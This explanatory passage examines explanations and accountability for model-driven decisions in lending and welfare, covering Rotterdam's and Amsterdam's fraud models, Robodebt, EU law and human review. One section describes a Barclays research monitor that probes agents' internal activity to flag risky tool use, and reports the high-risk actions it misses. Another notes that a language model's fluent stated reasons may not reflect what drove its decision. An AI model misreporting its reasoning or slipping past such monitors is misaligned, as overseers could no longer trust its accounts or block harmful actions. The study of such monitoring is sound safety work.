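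The claim is much stronger for a language model that reads a whole application, including bank statements and letters, and decides by itself. Its inputs are thousands of words instead of a few dozen named facts. The lender could ask the model for its reasons, but a fluent answer might not describe what determined the decision. If the lender can't check, it can't be confident that its letters to applicants are accurate, and using the model could break the law.

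Lenders can avoid much of this problem by dividing the work between two models. A language model could extract the applicant's income, debts and payment history from the documents, and a smaller model could make the decision from those figures. The reasons would then come from the smaller model, and an applicant could dispute a wrong figure. Lenders would lose any other useful information the language model might have drawn from the documents, so the legal duty has a drawback even where it doesn't rule out using one.

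### Reading an agent's activity before it acts

Banks also want to use language models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and can use tools such as a market data feed or an order system. Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat, who work in quantitative analytics at Barclays, have proposed a way to monitor such agents with mechanistic interpretability. Their method examines the model's internal activity just before each action, when the bank can still block it or send it to a person. Ordinary logs record a trade only after the agent has placed it.

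*Beyond the Black Box*, a May 2026 paper that shares its main title with the same team's 2025 paper on language models in finance, describes a way to predict a model's tool use from its internal activity. The method averages the model's activity over the last 32 tokens before each decision, then uses sparse autoencoders to turn that average into features. One probe uses the features to predict whether the next step needs a tool. Another predicts whether the next tool action is low risk, such as looking something up, medium risk, such as writing a file, or high risk, such as sending an email or changing a password.

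The researchers tested two open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, on recorded tasks they hadn't used to train the probes. They also tried probes without the autoencoders.

| Accuracy | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, autoencoder features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Tool needed, plain probe | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Risk level, autoencoder features | 90.3% | 88.5% |
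| Risk level, plain probe | 94.0% | 96.3% |

The probe's 90.3 percent accuracy on risk is only slightly better than the 88.8 percent a program would have scored by always answering "low", because 876 of the 987 actions in that test were low risk. The high-risk actions matter more to a bank, and the probe identified 49 of 69. It rated 17 of the other 20 as low risk.

The tool probe was more useful. When the researchers replayed 760 tasks with GPT-OSS, the model failed to use a tool in 34 percent of the steps that needed one, as when an agent quotes a share price from memory instead of looking it up. The probe flagged about three-quarters of these failures. But in the main test it wrongly indicated that a tool was needed in 23 percent of the steps that didn't need one, so staff would have many false alarms to check.

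Plain probes were more accurate in all of these comparisons, as they had been in Google DeepMind's work on harmful prompts. Shater and Tatsat accept this and keep the autoencoders because an auditor can see which features led to a warning. That is reasonable if the features are informative. Gemma's leading risk features mostly concern passwords and logging in, which makes sense. But GPT-OSS's include "motivation / overcoming challenges", and its main features for needing a tool concern numbers and formal language. An auditor would learn little from those about why an agent was about to make a mistake.

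The researchers also switched off the leading features to see whether the probe's answer changed. Switching off ten features changed 4 of 10 answers for GPT-OSS, while switching off 200 changed only 1 of 10 for Gemma. This tests what the monitor relies on, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show that the features cause the agent to use a tool.

Performance on a second benchmark was mixed. Without retraining, the tool probe still matched the correct answer 87.7 percent of the time for GPT-OSS and 77.7 percent for Gemma. The risk probe did much worse. In one trading task, it rated all five steps as high risk, including checking an account balance and looking up an order, although the researchers had labeled only placing the order as high risk. A bank that blocked every action the probe rated high risk would have prevented the agent from carrying out any of the task.

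There is no evidence that Barclays uses the method to control live agents. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) calls it a "research setup". Like most interpretability methods, the method wouldn't work on a closed model that a bank rents from a vendor.

The 2025 *Beyond the Black Box* paper is further from practical use. One of its experiments looked for biased language in loan files by measuring what share of a text's active features related to bias. A sentence that called a single mother a high risk scored 41 percent, and one about income and debts scored 25 percent. The researchers wrote these examples themselves. Because the method detects biased wording, it could also miss a model that used an applicant's postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity. Another experiment used autoencoder features of news headlines to predict whether share prices would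 rise or fall. Features for place names were among the most important. That could reflect a real pattern among regional companies, but picking a few features out of thousands because they match past prices risks choosing ones that matched by chance and have no predictive value.

### What US bank supervisors now ask for

For 15 years, the main US text on such risks was the model risk management guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. They and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't binding, but supervisors can still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe.

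Much of the guidance would help with the problems of trading models. It recommends testing models on data from outside the sample and from other periods, and monitoring for changes in markets. It also tells banks to consider the combined risk of models that share data, assumptions or methods. But a bank can examine only its own models, so following the guidance wouldn't reveal that nine competitors hold the same shares.

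When evaluating a model's theory is impractical, the guidance says that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A bank could therefore support an opaque credit model by examining how it works or by comparing its results with those of a simpler one. The guidance also covers vendor models, even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret. If the need is urgent, a bank may use a model before validating it, preferably with limits on its use.

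The new guidance covers less than the old. Management Solutions (2026), a consultancy, notes that the new guidance defines a model more narrowly. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The agencies excluded generative AI and AI agents from the new guidance because they consider both too new and fast-changing. As a result, a bank that assesses loans with an ordinary statistical model has detailed federal advice on validating it, while one that uses a language model is told to rely on its own risk management.

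Other documents have begun to fill that gap. In a 2026 framework, the OCC explains to examiners how to evaluate banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions and market activities. The framework covers human control, testing, monitoring and record-keeping, and suggests sorting uses by risk. State agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, have similar guidance. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk levels that examiners may use.

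The federal agencies said in April that they would soon ask for public comments on how banks use AI, including generative models and agents. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that state attorneys general want Congress to go further and bring agents under federal oversight.

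## Public services: whether people are owed reasons that testing cannot give

People can try another bank if one refuses them, but if the state refuses them a benefit, they usually have nowhere else to go. This is one argument for making public bodies give reasons for their decisions, however accurate their systems are on average.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to refuse 10,000 claims a year, and 95 percent of the refusals are right. The 500 people wrongly refused can't point out the mistake unless they know what counted against them. If told, one of them might see at once that the second income on their file belongs to a neighbour with the same name.

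That argument gets weaker as the model improves, but another one doesn't. A public body may act only on grounds the law allows, and an accuracy test measures whether a model's answers were right, not what they were based on. A fraud model that picked out people who speak poor Dutch might find more fraud than random checks and still discriminate illegally. The people it picked couldn't challenge this unless they knew about it.

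It is less clear what an agency owes someone it only selects for investigation. Agencies select some people at random and have no reasons to give them. They also worry that explaining a selection would teach fraudsters to avoid it. But people cannot change some of the factors that lead to a check, such as their age, and an agency can give its reasons once the investigation is over. Investigations can do harm even when they find nothing. In Rotterdam, investigators reportedly sorted through people's laundry and counted their toothbrushes.

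### Officials' reasons can be unreliable too

Defenders of opaque models reply that people's stated reasons are often wrong. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch and explained a choice they hadn't made.

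Caseworkers can be biased too. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the city's staff, working without a model, wrongly investigated women more often than men.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an official's letter describes what went on in the official's head. But a letter also commits the agency to a ground that others can check. If it says a claimant has savings above €7,000, the claimant can produce a bank statement showing €5,200, and a tribunal can overturn the refusal whatever the official was thinking. A biased official can still search some people's files more closely than others' until he or she finds a valid ground. A model that selects people for investigation can have the same effect on thousands of files.

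### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check by hand. One of its inputs was whether the claimant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that staff received no information about why the model had given a claim a high score.

The authorities wrongly accused more than 20,000 families of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, according to PS News (2023). The model's contribution to the harm is unclear. Much of the harm came from a policy that anyone could understand, which made parents repay a whole year's benefit for small mistakes. The country's highest administrative court accepted this policy until October 2019.

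Parents learned very little about the decisions against them. When some obtained their files in 2019, officials had blacked out many of the pages. A lawyer, journalists and members of parliament uncovered the scandal by following individual families' cases, not by examining the model. The Dutch data protection authority later examined the use of nationality and in 2020 found it unlawful and discriminatory.

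### Rotterdam's 500 trees

Much more is known about the model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to decide which welfare recipients to investigate. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes it as a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the results of many decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. It had 500 trees and 315 inputs. The city investigated the people with the highest scores, about 1,000 a year on average.

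After records requests and months of negotiation, the city gave the journalists its code, the list of inputs, its own evaluations and finally the model. It refused to release the training data but accidentally included it in the code of some charts.

The model was only 50 percent better at finding fraud than picking people at random. About 21 percent of recipients chosen at random had broken some rule, so perhaps 315 of every 1,000 people the model selected had done so. The other 685 would have gone through an investigation despite having broken no rule. Age was by far the most important input, and young people got higher scores, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample. Some inputs were caseworkers' opinions. One caseworker wrote that a woman's "clothing, makeup, and/or hairstyle" were unsuitable for a job application, according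 to a WIRED article published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

To test for bias, the journalists ran the model on two copies of the data that differed in only one characteristic. The model flagged 2.2 times as many people when everyone's Dutch was set to poor as when it was set to strong. The journalists needed the model and the data for this test, but they didn't have to follow the model's 500 decision trees. They couldn't test whether higher scores matched higher rates of fraud, because the city withheld the results of past investigations.

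Rotterdam says its own tests also found bias, and that it changed the inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021. The model's code included another bias check, which the city admitted it never used. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that officials could have spotted the biases before using the model by examining its input categories. That would have taken far less work than a two-year investigation.

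### Amsterdam's readable replacement

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, a model that chose which new welfare applications to investigate. It was an explainable boosting machine, closely related to the additive model that Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia. It had 15 inputs, none of them gender or nationality. The city released its code, documents and several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals.

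The city tested the first version on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The results by citizenship were:

| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. No adjustment could have removed all of these differences. The share of a group wrongly flagged equals the share flagged multiplied by the share of flags that are wrong, which for Dutch applicants is 34.6% × 39.6% = 13.7%. If the model flags the groups at different rates, it can equalise only one of the other two figures. The city chose to equalise the share of each group wrongly flagged, because it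 wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

It did this by giving some past cases more weight in training and others less, and most of the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities disappeared. In the summer of 2023, the city used the new version on real applications. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also mostly increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. The city shelved the model that November.

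Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of people. This would explain the extra investigations, but not why the bias reversed.

Officials could inspect every part of the model, but they didn't learn of the reversal until they ran the pilot. Because the model was readable, the city could have accurately told each applicant why they were flagged, but an accurate explanation of a bad selection mainly gives the applicant grounds for complaint.

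### Robodebt, a rule anyone could follow

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic rather than a learned model. Between 2015 and 2019 the government compared the fortnightly income that welfare recipients had reported with tax office records of their annual income. It divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the average as the person's income for each fortnight.

In an invented example, a woman earns $1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her annual income is $20,800, which averages $800 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200 a fortnight, a system that uses this average calculates that the government overpaid her by $300 a fortnight and sends her a bill for $3,900, which she does not owe.

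The law based benefits on what people earned each fortnight, so an average couldn't prove a debt. Government lawyers had warned of this in 2014. The government nevertheless raised more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against over 400,000 people, many of whom had to find old payslips to disprove them. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled against the method in individual cases. The government did not appeal, but it kept using the method. It conceded only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case.

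Being able to read a system's rule protects people from it only if someone also checks the rule against the law and a successful challenge affects other people's cases.

### What European law requires

The European Union's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Organisations may use such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. People subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

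The EU's top court, the Court of Justice, explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought Dun & Bradstreet should hand over its formula, her value for each factor, and other people's scores for comparison.

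The judges required the company to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a way the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is an adequate explanation, and the company must meet this requirement however complex its system is. If it claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

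The words "actually applied" matter most for opaque models. As with credit refusals in the United States, the organisation needs some way to check that its explanation is accurate and not just plausible.

This right covers only decisions that a machine makes alone, but the court interprets that category broadly. In 2023, the court ruled in SCHUFA that a credit score counts as an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. It is less clear whether a flag that only starts an investigation would count.

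Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, because it also covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk AI system's output. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing claims for public benefits. People harmed by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". But the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk.

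| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR: information about the logic of an automated decision | Applies now |
| AI Act, Article 86: explanation of a decision that relied on a high-risk system | Not postponed, but can't be used until 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: main duties for high-risk uses such as benefits and credit | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: the same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
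| AI Act: high-risk systems for public authorities that are already in use by December 2027 | 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly first |

While the delay was still a proposal, the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) explained that Article 86 could apply on time but would have no practical effect while no system legally counted as high-risk. Enforcement may also be weak. The text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* doesn't list Article 86 among the duties that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, and each country decides how far its public bodies can be fined.

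The GDPR could change too. The Commission has proposed moving away from the general ban on fully automated decisions, according to AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels. The campaign group EDRi reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft from the member states dropped that change. Turki (2026) reported in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that the wider changes to the GDPR were still only proposals in mid-November.

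### What would have changed the decision

The ruling on Dun & Bradstreet suggests a way to explain a decision without looking inside the model. It says a court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed such counterfactual explanations in 2017. If f is the model, x is the person's data and the agency investigates anyone who scores t or more, a program looks for the altered data x′ that

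minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < t

where d measures how much has changed. The program only has to run the model repeatedly, so this works for any model.

Suppose an agency investigates housing benefit claims that score 50 or more. A 24-year-old woman who has moved three times in two years scores 54. She hasn't passed a language test, and her income varies by €300 from month to month. The agency reruns the model with one fact changed at a time:

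| Change | Score | Investigated? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | Yes |
| Two moves instead of three | 49 | No |
| Income varies by €250 | 49 | No |
| Aged 32 | 49 | No |
| Language test passed | 41 | No |

If the agency tells her about the moves, she may notice that it counted two weeks at her sister's flat as a change of address. She can get that corrected without knowing anything else about the model.

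But every line in the table is true, and the agency chooses which to send. If it mentions only the moves, she won't learn that the language test mattered most, which might be grounds for a discrimination complaint. Requiring the agency to report the smallest change wouldn't settle this, because someone has to decide how many years of age equal one move.

The changes can also be unrealistic. The table holds everything else fixed, but a 32-year-old would probably have a different work history too. A change that would help now might not help after the agency retrains its model. When a language model reads claimants' letters, it isn't obvious what to change, and rewording a sentence without altering its meaning might change the result.

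An agency could reduce selective reporting by always disclosing the effect of sensitive characteristics and close substitutes for them, such as language. A regulator would still need to run the test across everyone's data, as the journalists did in Rotterdam, because one person's results can't show a pattern.

### Whether human reviewers correct the model

Many governments rely on officials to review what a model recommends. In 2022 Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require this kind of oversight and concluded from earlier research that people mostly can't do what the policies expect.

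From 2014, Poland's job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100. That is a very low rate for a system based on a short questionnaire about someone's life, though it doesn't prove the clerks were failing, since the system might usually have been right.

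Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and for a time a technical fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. Staff also had other information, including what the caller had said and the family's records.

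Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, and found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a human. The researchers didn't find this pattern among 1,345 civil servants tested shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. They suspected that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade.

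Reviewers' behaviour may also affect people's legal rights. If officials approve nearly everything a model recommends, a claimant can argue that the agency "draws strongly" on the model's output, as in the SCHUFA case, and so owes the fuller GDPR explanation.

An agency can measure how well review works by slipping files with known wrong recommendations into the normal workload. If caseworkers correct 20 out of 50, about 60 percent of similar errors are probably getting through. More careful review would catch some of these, but not the errors that look correct on paper. A caseworker who has only the file the model used will find out that a second income in it belongs to a neighbour only if the claimant knows to mention it.
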